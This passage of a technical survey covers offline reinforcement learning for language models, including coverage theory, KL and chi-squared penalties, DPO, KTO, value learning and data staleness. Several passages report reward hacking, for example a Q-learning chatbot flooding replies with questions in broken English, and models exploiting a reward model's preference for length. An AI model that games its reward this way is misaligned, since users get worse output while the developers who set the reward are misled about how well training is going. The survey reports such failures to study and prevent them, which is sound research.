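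Language models can't meet the all-policy condition in its literal form. If training can settle on any one of M responses, at least one of them has a reference probability of 1/M or less, so the coefficient is at least M. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. Any useful guarantee for a chat model therefore requires restricting which policies training can reach, or assuming that rewards follow patterns that carry over from one response to another.

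### Why a KL penalty gives incomplete protection

The KL penalty keeps the new model close to the reference, but it still allows the large ratios π/π_ref that matter, because it averages their logarithms. Suppose a new policy gives 1% probability to a response that the reference would write once in a trillion times, and otherwise behaves as before. The ratio for that response is 10¹⁰ and the coverage coefficient is about 10⁸, but the KL divergence is only 0.22. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that, with the KL divergence held to κ, the ratio can still reach roughly $e^{\kappa/\pi(y \mid x)}$.

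*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding to the KL penalty a second penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the probability ratio itself and equals $C^{\pi}$ apart from constants. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under the KL penalty alone can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. With the χ² penalty added, the limit is about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this lowers the limit from about 22,000 to about 11.

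They illustrate the difference with a problem that has four responses. The reference gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of logged pairs, and a worthless response takes up the rest. One of the rare responses is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, but the reward model doesn't know which. With n = 1,000, about 13% of logs contain neither, and the reward model can then favour the wrong one. At β = 0.05, this would produce the following policies:

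| Policy | Safe response | Wrong rare response | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| KL penalty | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0.02 |
| KL and χ² penalties | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

Part of the failure is due to missing information, since no method could find the rare good response from such a log. The rest is due to the algorithm. The data were enough to show that the safe response is better than the worthless one, but the KL-regularised policy did not achieve that gain.

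A stronger KL penalty would have avoided most of the damage here. At β = 0.15, the KL-regularised policy gives the safe response 94% of the time and earns 0.47. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to show that adjusting β doesn't fix the method in general. A developer also can't tell from the log whether the reward model's estimates are wrong, and a large β sacrifices reward when they are right.

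Their guarantee for the combined penalty needs only single-policy coverage. For any comparison policy π*, with β tuned to it, the shortfall in true reward is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The proof assumes that the logged pairs come from the reference model, that users choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that the trained model can represent the ideal policy. The Bradley-Terry assumption matters a lot. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be circular (users prefer A to B, B to C and C to A), no algorithm can achieve a guarantee from single-policy coverage.

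They also compared a training method built on this penalty with DPO, using a one-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts. At a standard setting, the new method won 56.5% of comparisons against a baseline and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the noise. With a tenth of the β and four passes through the data, the new method won 51.6% and DPO won 0.5%. The same β doesn't give both methods equally strong penalties, so the test shows that the new method tolerates a small β much better, but not that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

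The KL penalty is also hard to apply in offline training. The divergence is an average over the new policy's responses, so measuring it requires sampling from the new model. DPO uses only logged responses, and Song and colleagues prove that its result can be infinitely far from the reference in KL divergence, even though its loss is derived from a KL-regularised objective. They show that DPO needs all-policy coverage. If the developer instead generates fresh responses and scores them with a reward model trained on the log, as Meta did, the record has to cover only policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference. This weaker condition is by no means guaranteed, because the coverage coefficient can be exponentially large even for these nearby policies.

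### How much data is enough

Recent work gives a clearer answer for the KL-regularised objective itself, reward minus penalty. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, show that single-policy coverage is both sufficient and necessary for a fast rate of learning, in which halving the shortfall takes twice the data rather than four times. Ji and colleagues then settled the amount of data almost completely for the simplest case, with a finite list of prompts and responses. Using the count-based penalty, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall from the best regularised policy is

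$$\frac{SAC}{\beta n}\;\;\text{if } \beta \ge \sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}}\;\;\text{otherwise}$$

where C is the worst-case coverage coefficient of that best policy. Ji and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better across all problems of this kind. The results assume independent log entries, a known reference policy that also wrote the logged responses, and average rewards between 0 and 1 that don't change.

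If we take the observed rates as true, C is 7.3 for the log of three replies at β = 0.04, and the bound is about 0.15. This is larger than the 0.10 difference between the best and worst replies, so the theory gives no useful guarantee for this log. The bound is even weaker for a chat log in which every prompt is different, because S then equals n and the bound never falls below 1, no matter how much traffic the service records.

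Zhao and colleagues avoid this by replacing the list of prompts with a family of possible reward functions, so that reactions to one prompt are evidence about others. The guarantee then depends on the true reward function belonging to that family, which nobody can verify for a neural network trained on clicks. They also find that for a class of stronger penalties, which includes χ², the fast rate needs no coverage condition and no pessimism. This result is weaker than it sounds because the target includes the penalty. A strong penalty gives rarely logged responses a low score by definition, so the learner no longer needs an accurate estimate of their reward.

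Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, extends the analysis to tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, such as a conversation in which the user's next message is unpredictable. For a shortfall of ε, some problems require data in proportion to

$$\frac{K\,C\,H^3}{\epsilon\,\max(\epsilon,\beta)}$$

where K is the number of combinations of state and action, and H is the effective number of steps. With everything else fixed, doubling the length of the task multiplies this requirement by eight. Liu also shows that a method that takes observed averages at face value can lose a large part of the achievable reward when β is small and many actions are rare, even if the record covers the best policy well. The pessimistic method avoids that loss.

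Liu proves that the pessimistic method needs no more than this amount of data, up to logarithmic factors, when the penalty strength β is at least 1.4H. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so at that strength the best policy can at most roughly double the probability that the reference model gives any action. For weaker penalties, the matching result holds only once the log contains a minimum number of examples of each relevant action. Liu also proves it only for data with a fixed sampling plan, which excludes ordinary logs of conversations.

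## Offline training methods for language models

There are theoretical limits to what can be learned from a fixed log, and the choice of algorithm depends mainly on what each record contains. Some methods learn directly from the logged responses by imitating the good ones, weighting rewards by propensity, estimating the value of each step, or training on preferences. Others train a reward model on the log and use it to score new responses that the policy generates.

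### Imitating good responses

The simplest method keeps the responses with high rewards and fine-tunes the model on them. With a threshold c, it maximises

$$\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\,r_i \ge c\,]\,\log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where the indicator is 1 for a response that passes and 0 otherwise. The log only needs prompts, responses and rewards. In one update, the optimiser takes a batch of kept responses, computes the probability the model gives to each token, and changes the parameters to raise those probabilities. Rejected responses have no effect.

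Filtering the log of three replies leaves 111 clicked displays, 80 of A, 27 of B and 4 of C. A model that imitates them perfectly gives A 72% of the time, B 24% and C 4%. Its expected CTR is 11.6%, compared with 11.1% for the old model. Each reply's new probability is its old one times its CTR divided by the average CTR, so a reply with twice the average CTR becomes only twice as common. The method is safe because it stays close to the log, but this also limits how much it can improve on the old model.

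Filtering also can't add behaviour that the log lacks. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, used filtering to train a student model on dialogues with a teacher model that had extra information, such as the correct answer. They generated the dialogues once, kept those in which the student reached a correct solution, and trained on the student's turns. They also wanted the student to ask questions, which a reward for correct solutions doesn't explicitly encourage, so they inserted questions into the training dialogues in a separate preliminary stage. After a wrong attempt at turn t, a generated question replaced the student's message with probability 0.75^t, which is 75% on the first turn and 32% on the fourth.

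A less wasteful version keeps every response and gives it a weight. Suppose the logging policy μ is also the reference model. The best policy under the KL-regularised objective is then proportional to μ(y | x) e^{A/β}, where A is the advantage, and fitting a model to that policy means maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\,e^{A(x,y)/\beta}\,\log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

This is ordinary fine-tuning with each example's loss multiplied by e^{A/β}. At β = 0.5, a response with an advantage of 0.5 counts 2.7 times as much as an average one, and a response with an advantage of −0.5 counts 0.37 times as much. Training still teaches the model to imitate the worse response, but less strongly.

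A small β can let a few examples dominate. At β = 0.1, an example with a reward of 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one with a reward of 0, so developers usually cap the weights. The weights also have to use each reply's average reward. If each display in the log of three replies is weighted by its own reward of 0 or 1, lowering β moves the policy back toward the filtered one, with 72% for A and 4% for C. With the observed CTRs as the average rewards, weighted imitation reproduces the KL-regularised policies calculated earlier and depends on C's four clicks in the same way.

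### Weighting rewards by propensity

Imitation copies the old model's reply frequencies along with its successes, so a common mediocre reply keeps most of its probability. Propensity-weighted learning removes this effect by directly maximising the propensity estimate of the new policy's average reward, (1/n) Σ w_i r_i, where n is the number of rows in the log, and w_i and r_i are the importance weight and reward of response i.

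The log must include the propensity of each response, but one response per prompt is enough. In each update, the optimiser divides the response's current probability by its logged propensity to get a weight, multiplies the weight by the reward, and moves the parameters along ∇ log π in proportion to the result. At the start, all the weights are 1 and the step is the same as in reward-weighted imitation. Once C's probability has risen from 2% to 20%, each click on C has a weight of 10, which pushes C's probability up further. Without another constraint, the policy ends up always giving C.

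Swaminathan and Joachims addressed this in 2015 with counterfactual risk minimization. Their objective caps the weights and subtracts a multiple of the estimate's standard error:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i \;-\; \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{n}}, \qquad u_i = \min(M, w_i)\, r_i$$

With λ = 2 and a cap M too high to matter here, a policy that always gives A scores 0.079, one that always gives B scores 0.093, and one that always gives C scores almost zero. This is again pessimism, but applied to a whole policy rather than to single replies, so it also works when prompts never repeat.

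A flexible model can still get an inflated estimate by memorising the log. Suppose every prompt is different, each response had a propensity of 0.1, and users clicked on 20% of them. A policy that gives every clicked response a probability of 1 has an estimated CTR of 200%. With different reward values, the estimate can instead favour avoiding the logged responses. If a click scores 0 and no click scores −1, a policy that never produces a logged response gets the maximum score of 0, whatever it writes instead.

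Swaminathan and Joachims proposed dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SN}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This self-normalised estimate stays within the range of the logged rewards, and adding a constant to every reward no longer changes which policy scores best. A policy can still score well by memorising the log, since one that gives only clicked responses has an estimated CTR of 100%, so a developer has to check the policy on prompts held back from training.

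Deterministic logs, in which the service always showed its most probable response, are a bigger problem. Every logged propensity is 1, so the objective becomes the average of π(y_i | x_i) r_i. If no reward is negative, the policy can maximise this average by repeating every logged response with a reward above zero. It then repeats a response with a reward of 0.1 as readily as one with a reward of 0.9, because the log contains no alternative response for the same prompt.

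Self-normalisation helps a little here. Its gradient is

$$\nabla \hat V_{\mathrm{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(r_i - \hat V_{\mathrm{SN}})\,\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

so the optimiser makes responses with below-average rewards less likely. But an average reward on an easy prompt may be higher than an excellent one on a hard prompt, and the log gives no evidence about what to write instead. Any improvement has to come from similarities between prompts. If brief answers did well on some prompts and long ones did badly on similar prompts, the model may learn to be brief on both.

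### Learning the value of each step

The methods above give every step of a rollout the same credit. If an agent takes 20 good steps and one that ruins the task, filtering throws away all 21. Value learning instead estimates the future reward from each step separately. It needs records of the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. For a language model, an action can be a token, a message or a tool call.

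Ordinary Q-learning fails offline because its targets include the overrated values of actions that nobody tried. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty on those values. For each logged step, it minimises

$$\Big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \max_{a'} \bar Q(s',a')\Big)^2 \;+\; \alpha\Big(\log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a)\Big)$$

where Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the network. Suppose Q gives the logged token 0.5, an untried token 0.9 and a third token 0.1. If the step size times α is 0.5, the penalty's part of one update raises the logged token to 0.84 and lowers the other two to 0.66 and −0.01. The untried token no longer looks best.

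When the actions are tokens, the penalty in conservative Q-learning (CQL) is the usual next-token prediction loss, with the Q-values as logits. A large penalty weight α therefore makes CQL imitate the whole log, including its bad responses, while a small α leaves the Q-values of untried tokens overestimated. The best α depends on how large those errors are, which can't be measured from the log.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids asking about untried actions at all. It trains a second network V(s) on logged actions only, with a loss that penalises errors unevenly:

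$$\big|\,\tau - \mathbb{1}[\,Q(s,a) < V(s)\,]\,\big|\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2$$

V is the average value of the logged actions at τ = 0.5 and approaches the value of the best logged action as τ approaches 1. If the log contains three actions equally often, with values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, then V is 0.5 at τ = 0.5 and about 0.72 at τ = 0.9. A fourth action that isn't in the log doesn't affect V, even if its Q-value is an absurd 2. An IQL update adjusts V using this loss, moves Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′), and then trains the policy to imitate the logged actions, with weights based on the advantage Q − V.

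IQL can overestimate value when outcomes depend on chance, because it treats lucky outcomes as the result of choices that the policy could repeat. In a chat log, each context usually occurs once, so a large Q-network can memorise that one conversation ended in a purchase and another didn't. If 30% of conversations succeed whatever the model writes, a memorising Q-network and τ = 0.9 give a V of about 0.79, when the true value is 0.3.

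Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) adapts IQL to text. It treats each token as an action, adds a penalty like CQL's, and uses the values while generating text. A model trained to imitate the log proposes the next token, and the values change the proposal:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{im}}(a \mid s)\; e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}$$

Suppose the imitation model gives three tokens 60%, 30% and 10%, and their advantages are −0.1, 0 and 0.2. At β = 0.1, the adjusted probabilities are about 18%, 24% and 59%. The developer can change β after training, but the service has to compute Q and V for each token it generates, and an error in either affects every token that follows.

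### Early experiments with chat logs

Natasha Jaques and colleagues applied offline reinforcement learning to conversations in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They argued that collecting data from people is expensive and that developers must test a model offline before releasing it. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues used Q-learning on 45,179 pairs of a user message and a reply, taken from conversations with a varied set of dialogue models.

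The 2020 study began with 30 possible rewards, including the user's sentiment and the length of the conversation, and checked each against the upvotes and downvotes some users had given. Conversation length failed the check because upvoted replies didn't score higher on it. The rewards the researchers kept included those for cheerful or laughing users, questions from the bot, and little repetition.

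The policy chose one token at a time from a vocabulary of 20,000. To keep it close to normal language, the researchers changed the reward of each token to

$$\frac{r}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where p is a language model trained beforehand on film dialogue and Reddit conversations. The average of the last two terms is the negative KL divergence, so c does the same job as β. The researchers also ran the target network several times with random parts switched off and used the lowest estimate, a simple form of pessimism.

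They then recruited 80 crowd workers to chat with the trained models and rate them on five seven-point scales. The last column below is a score that combines signals such as sentiment and laughter in the workers' own messages, where zero is the average.

| Model | Total rating | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Language model before reinforcement learning | 16.0 | −0.04 |
| Plain Q-learning | 8.7 | 0.01 |
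| Q-learning with the lowest estimate | 9.4 | −0.12 |
| Q-learning limited to likely tokens | 10.2 | −0.20 |
| Q-learning with a KL penalty | 12.2 | 0.10 |
| The same, with a soft maximum | 11.3 | 0.25 |

Plain Q-learning exploited the reward for questions by producing little else, in broken English and at the maximum length. The KL penalty prevented most of this, and Jaques and colleagues found that the method with the penalty did statistically significantly better than the other offline methods. But people still rated every trained model below the one it started from. The model with the best user reactions scored almost five points lower in total, so training had improved the signals but made the conversations worse. The researchers suspect that the small log pushed the models towards a narrow set of repetitive replies.

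They also conclude that manual votes were too rare to train on and that implicit signals work better. Their ratings give little support for this. A model trained on votes alone scored 14.5, while models trained on user laughter and sentiment scored 14.3 and 14.4, with margins of error of about 2. The best single reward, at 15.5, penalised repetition, which a developer can measure without any users.

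### A critic that writes its judgements

Value learning has had limited success with language models since then. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that earlier attempts had not convincingly beaten standard fine-tuning. They attribute this to scoring each action with a single number, which doesn't tell the policy how to improve, and they replace the number with a short written evaluation. The same language model, with a different prompt for each task, chooses an action, predicts what will follow it, and rewrites the action.

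An update on a logged step goes as follows:

1. The model reads what happened after the action and predicts the rest of the task in a few sentences.
2. It combines the actual event and the prediction into a new description, with a verdict on the action.
3. Training teaches the critic to write that description from the state and action alone.
4. The model rewrites the action in light of the critic's verdict.
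5. Training teaches the policy to produce the rewritten action the first time.

The first three steps serve the same purpose as the Q-learning target, but use text instead of r + γQ. In one example, a customer wants to exchange several items, but the shop allows only one change per order. When the agent is about to change the first item, the critic predicts that the second change will fail, and the rewritten action is to first ask whether the customer wants anything else changed.

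Hong and colleagues tested the method on τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, edits a database and has to follow company rules. They trained on retail tasks and also tested on airline tasks. These are the shares of tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

| Method | 7B, retail | 7B, airline | 32B, retail | 32B, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% | 14% | 52% | 41% |
| GRPO | 32% | 11% | 49% | 39% |
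| Text critic, fresh data only | 42% | 22% | 56% | 43% |
| Text critic, half stored data | 39% | 21% | 58% | 41% |

The reported 30% gain over standard reinforcement learning on retail tasks matches the smaller model's result, but the larger one improved on PPO by only 8% with fresh data. The method had no advantage on mathematics problems, where the model takes a single action and the critic has no later steps to predict.

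A separate test supports the idea that written critiques help even when they are less accurate than numerical scores. Another model turned each critique into a predicted chance of success. On retail tasks, these predictions explained 33% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 18% for an untrained critic and 41% for an ordinary numerical critic. The 7B model solved only 29% of retail tasks when it chose the best of several sampled actions by text value, compared with 42% when it rewrote the action. The critique seems to help mostly because it describes what to change.

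None of these runs was fully offline. Even in the runs that used stored data, half of each batch was new, and a simulated customer answered the agent's latest messages. The method can in principle use a fixed log, but the experiment doesn't show whether the critic stays accurate without new outcomes to correct it.

### From the KL-regularised objective to DPO

When the log contains a better and a worse response to the same prompt, DPO can train on the pair without estimating any values. Its loss follows from the KL-regularised objective. For one prompt, the objective is

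$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

with

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1 and doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π*. Solving the second equation for the reward gives

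$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. Replacing π* with the model being trained gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

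In each update, the optimiser computes the probability of both responses under the trained model and the reference model, and uses these to calculate the margin m. It then moves the parameters along ∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l), scaled by β σ(−m). The factor σ(−m) is 0.5 at the start of training and falls to 0.12 when the margin reaches 2, so pairs that the model already orders correctly have less effect.

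DPO is designed to separate the preferred response from the rejected one, and it can do this while making both less likely. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 5 and that of the rejected one by 18. At β = 0.1, the margin rises from 0 to 1.3 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.24, although the model is now 148 times less likely to write the preferred response. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, which may be worse than either.

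This can't happen on a single pair if each response has its own adjustable score, because the update then raises the score of one and lowers the score of the other. A language model uses the same parameters for both. If g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a small step changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

This is negative when the gradients point in similar directions and g_l is much longer. For example, if their lengths are 1 and 3 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, the preferred response changes by −0.5 units and the rejected one by −7.5. The gradients are likely to be similar when the two responses differ in only a word or two, such as two office notices that are identical except that one gives the wrong reopening day.

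A common way to keep DPO from lowering the probability of the preferred response y_w is to add an imitation term, −λ log π(y_w | x), to the loss. Developers should also track the preferred responses' log-probabilities during training, because the DPO loss doesn't show whether they are falling.

### Training on single ratings with KTO

Most chat logs have no pairs, but some have a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses) trains on these. Let h be log(π/π_ref) for the response, and let z be an estimate of the current KL divergence from the reference, which stays fixed during the update. The loss is

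$$\lambda_{+}\big[1-\sigma(\beta(h-z))\big]\ \text{for a liked response}, \qquad \lambda_{-}\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z-h))\big]\ \text{for a disliked one}$$

Training makes a response more probable if it received a thumbs-up and less probable if it received a thumbs-down. The loss compares the response's gain in probability with z, the average gain of the policy's responses, so z takes the place of the missing second response.

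The push is strongest when h is close to z and weakens as h moves away in either direction. At β = 0.1, a liked response whose h is 60 below z gets only about 1% of the maximum push. This limits the damage from accidental ratings, but KTO may learn little from a correct rating of a response that is very unlikely under the model.

The weights λ₊ and λ₋ let the developer balance unequal numbers of ratings. With 80 thumbs-up and 120 thumbs-down, setting λ₊ to 1.5 times λ₋ gives both groups the same total weight. This doesn't correct for bias in which users chose to rate. Training on disliked responses has a further weakness, because lowering the probability of one response doesn't determine which others become more likely.

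### Scoring new responses with a reward model

Another method, which Meta used for AdLlama, is to train a reward model on a fixed set of user data and use it to score new responses that the policy writes to logged prompts. The policy can write several responses to each prompt, which GRPO needs and a chat log lacks, but it can also write text that the reward model scores incorrectly.

Learn-to-Ask applies this approach to conversations. In *Grounded in Reality*, Wei, Chen and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) used it to train a medical assistant on records of pharmacists questioning customers about their symptoms. They chose not to learn long-term values because they thought penalties like CQL's are often hard to tune and can be too pessimistic. They took the reward from what the pharmacist did later in the same conversation.

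Suppose a customer mentions a cold and a cough, and the pharmacist goes on to learn that there is no fever and that the cough brings up yellow phlegm. A language model extracts these facts as the targets for the first turn. The policy then writes five candidate messages, and another prompt to the same language model grades them. "Are you coughing up phlegm?" gets a question score of 1, a relevant but imprecise question gets 0.5, and an irrelevant one gets 0. When the pharmacist had nothing important left to learn, the policy should stop. The full reward is

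$$R = R_{\text{stop}}\,(1 + b\,R_{\text{ask}}) + R_{\text{format}}$$

R_stop is 1 if the policy correctly continued or stopped and 0 otherwise, so a good question at the wrong time gets no reward. R_format is higher for messages with one question, because otherwise the policy could ask several at once to raise the chance that one matched. The researchers also removed targets that appeared in almost every conversation, such as pregnancy, since the policy could have learned to ask about them regardless of the symptoms.

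They trained on 1,600 conversations and tested on 400:

| Method | 7B, precise questions | 7B, correct stops | 32B, precise questions | 32B, correct stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13% | 16% | 13% | 52% |
| Imitating the pharmacists | 8% | 74% | 11% | 87% |
| DPO | 5% | 36% | 4% | 87% |
| Learn-to-Ask | 41% | 93% | 37% | 88% |

Imitation taught the models when to stop asking but made their questions less precise. Wei and colleagues explain that pharmacists can collect the same facts in different orders, but imitation rewards only the question that was actually asked next. Scoring a question against all the facts still to be collected allows any sensible order.

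The setup of the comparison favours Learn-to-Ask over imitation and DPO. The same model graded responses in training and in the test, so some of the gain may come from learning what that model scores highly. The DPO pairs contrasted a pharmacist's message with an irrelevant one, which teaches little about choosing between relevant questions. The Learn-to-Ask prompt also included an instruction to ask exactly one question, which the prompt for imitation and DPO lacked.

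The researchers then trained a 32B model on over 100 times as much data and deployed it in an assistant that recommends over-the-counter medicines to thousands of people a day. In a four-week trial, it collected complete information in 93% of cases, and 88% of its questions were good. Some of the traffic went to the previous model as a control, but the paper doesn't report the control's results. Compared with historical data from a human service, 1.87 times as many conversations led to a purchase. Different customers or a different period could explain part of that, and more purchases don't necessarily mean better advice. The deployment shows that a model trained on a log can run a live service, but it doesn't show how much the training improved the model.

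Like imitation learning, Learn-to-Ask never trains the policy on situations that the policy's own earlier questions create, because every training prompt comes from a conversation that a pharmacist led.

### Matching the method to the log

| What the log contains | Method to try first | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| One response per prompt with a success or failure, and no propensities | Filtered imitation | Small gains; the old model's habits |
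| Reliable average or graded rewards | Imitation weighted by e^(A/β) | A few examples with most of the weight |
| Short, randomised responses with propensities | Propensity weighting with capped weights and a variance penalty | Memorisation; very large weights |
| Only the old model's most probable response | Filtered imitation, or a reward model that compares similar prompts | No evidence about alternatives |
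| Better and worse responses to the same prompt | DPO with an imitation term | Falling probability of the preferred response |
| Competing texts with click counts | DPO with confidence weights, as in CTOP, or a Bradley-Terry reward model | Noise in small counts |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single responses | KTO | Unrepresentative raters |
| Many multi-step records with states, actions and rewards | IQL or ILQL | Lucky outcomes that look like good choices |
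| Expert conversations without ratings | Rewards from later turns, as in Learn-to-Ask | A grader with its own biases |
| Enough reactions to predict how users will respond to new text | Reward model, then PPO or GRPO | Responses that the reward model overrates |

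## How old the training data may be

After choosing a training method, a developer has to decide how often to replace the responses the model trains on. The options range from never replacing them to replacing them before every update.

| Arrangement | Which model writes the training responses |
|---|---|
| One fixed dataset | One model, before training starts |
| Periodic refresh | The latest model at each refresh, whose responses then serve for tens to thousands of updates |
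| Training a few updates behind | A copy that keeps writing while training continues, and often receives the latest parameters |
| Fully on-policy training | The current model, before every update |

Most published experiments use rewards that a program or a reward model can compute quickly, so the researchers could refresh their data as often as the hardware allowed. If the rewards come from users, each refresh requires releasing a new model and waiting for their reactions.

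### Offline, semi-online and online training compared

DPO spread quickly after 2023 because it could train on a fixed set of pairs without generating anything. Lanchantin and colleagues recount that later comparisons found it performed worse than PPO, but did much better when developers repeatedly collected new pairs from the updated model. The 2024 paper *The Importance of Online Data* gave a theoretical reason: DPO needs data covering a much broader range of responses than a method that scores fresh responses does. Offline DPO can shift probability to a bad response that isn't in the dataset, but if the model keeps generating new responses to be scored, the bad one will eventually appear and get a low score.

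Lanchantin and colleagues measured how much of the gap periodic refreshes can close. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied the number of updates between synchronizations. In the mathematics task, a program compared the final answer with the correct one, and each DPO pair combined a random correct response with a random wrong one. In the instruction-following task, which used 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, a reward model scored the responses, and each pair combined the best with the worst. They tested GRPO only with a synchronization after every update because they saw no clear theoretical basis for using its loss on older responses.

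| Training | Updates between synchronizations | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never synchronized | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
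| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's gain on Math500 and AlpacaEval. In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every one. The standard errors are about 1 point on Math500 and 5 on AMC23, so the ranking of the refreshed runs is weak evidence that one interval is better than another. The evidence is less clear for instruction following. With a refresh every 10 updates, DPO scored 7 points below online DPO on Arena-Hard under one judge model, but within 2 points of it under another. Training with a refresh every 100 updates was too unstable to use on this task, perhaps partly because 32 updates covered the whole dataset.

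In the mathematics runs, the refreshed versions of DPO also updated the reference model, while the offline version kept the original, so the age of the data wasn't the only difference. When the researchers kept the reference fixed in online DPO there, its responses became very short and its reward fell. But the reference stayed fixed in all the instruction runs, and offline DPO still did much worse in those, so updating the reference can't explain the whole gap.

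The offline runs also had the advantage of training on data that the starting model had generated. A log may come from an older or different model, which would make its data off-policy from the first update.

Training on fresh responses doesn't correct a flawed reward. Online training on the instruction task lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, and responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. The model trained on both tasks at once avoided the loss in mathematics, scoring 57.3 on Math500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard.

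### How training handles a ratio of 5

PPO and GRPO tolerate some staleness because they compare each token's current probability with its probability under the model that wrote it. If μ is that older model, the objective for one token is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\mu(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

With the usual ε of 0.2, the clip function replaces a ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and one above 1.2 with 1.2. When the clipped term is smaller than the unclipped one, the token contributes nothing to the update, because the clipped term is a constant and has no gradient.

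Suppose the old model gave a token a probability of 10% and the current model gives it 50%, so the ratio is 5. The table shows the number that multiplies ∇ log π for this token under four rules.

| Rule | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full importance weight | +5 | −5 |
| PPO-style clipping at 0.8 and 1.2 | 0 | −5 |
| Truncating the weight at 2 | +2 | −2 |
| Masking weights above 2 | 0 | 0 |

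PPO-style clipping stops raising the probability of a token from a good response once that token has become much more probable. If the token belongs to a bad response, its probability has moved the wrong way, so clipping leaves its full weight in place to bring the probability down. Truncation keeps every token but gives this token less weight than it should have, and masking discards it. *Beyond Precision* (2026) describes truncation and masking as accepting some bias in exchange for less variance.

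Clipping also can't limit the first update after a refresh, because every ratio is 1 at that point. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* that if this update moves the policy too far, clipping doesn't pull it back.

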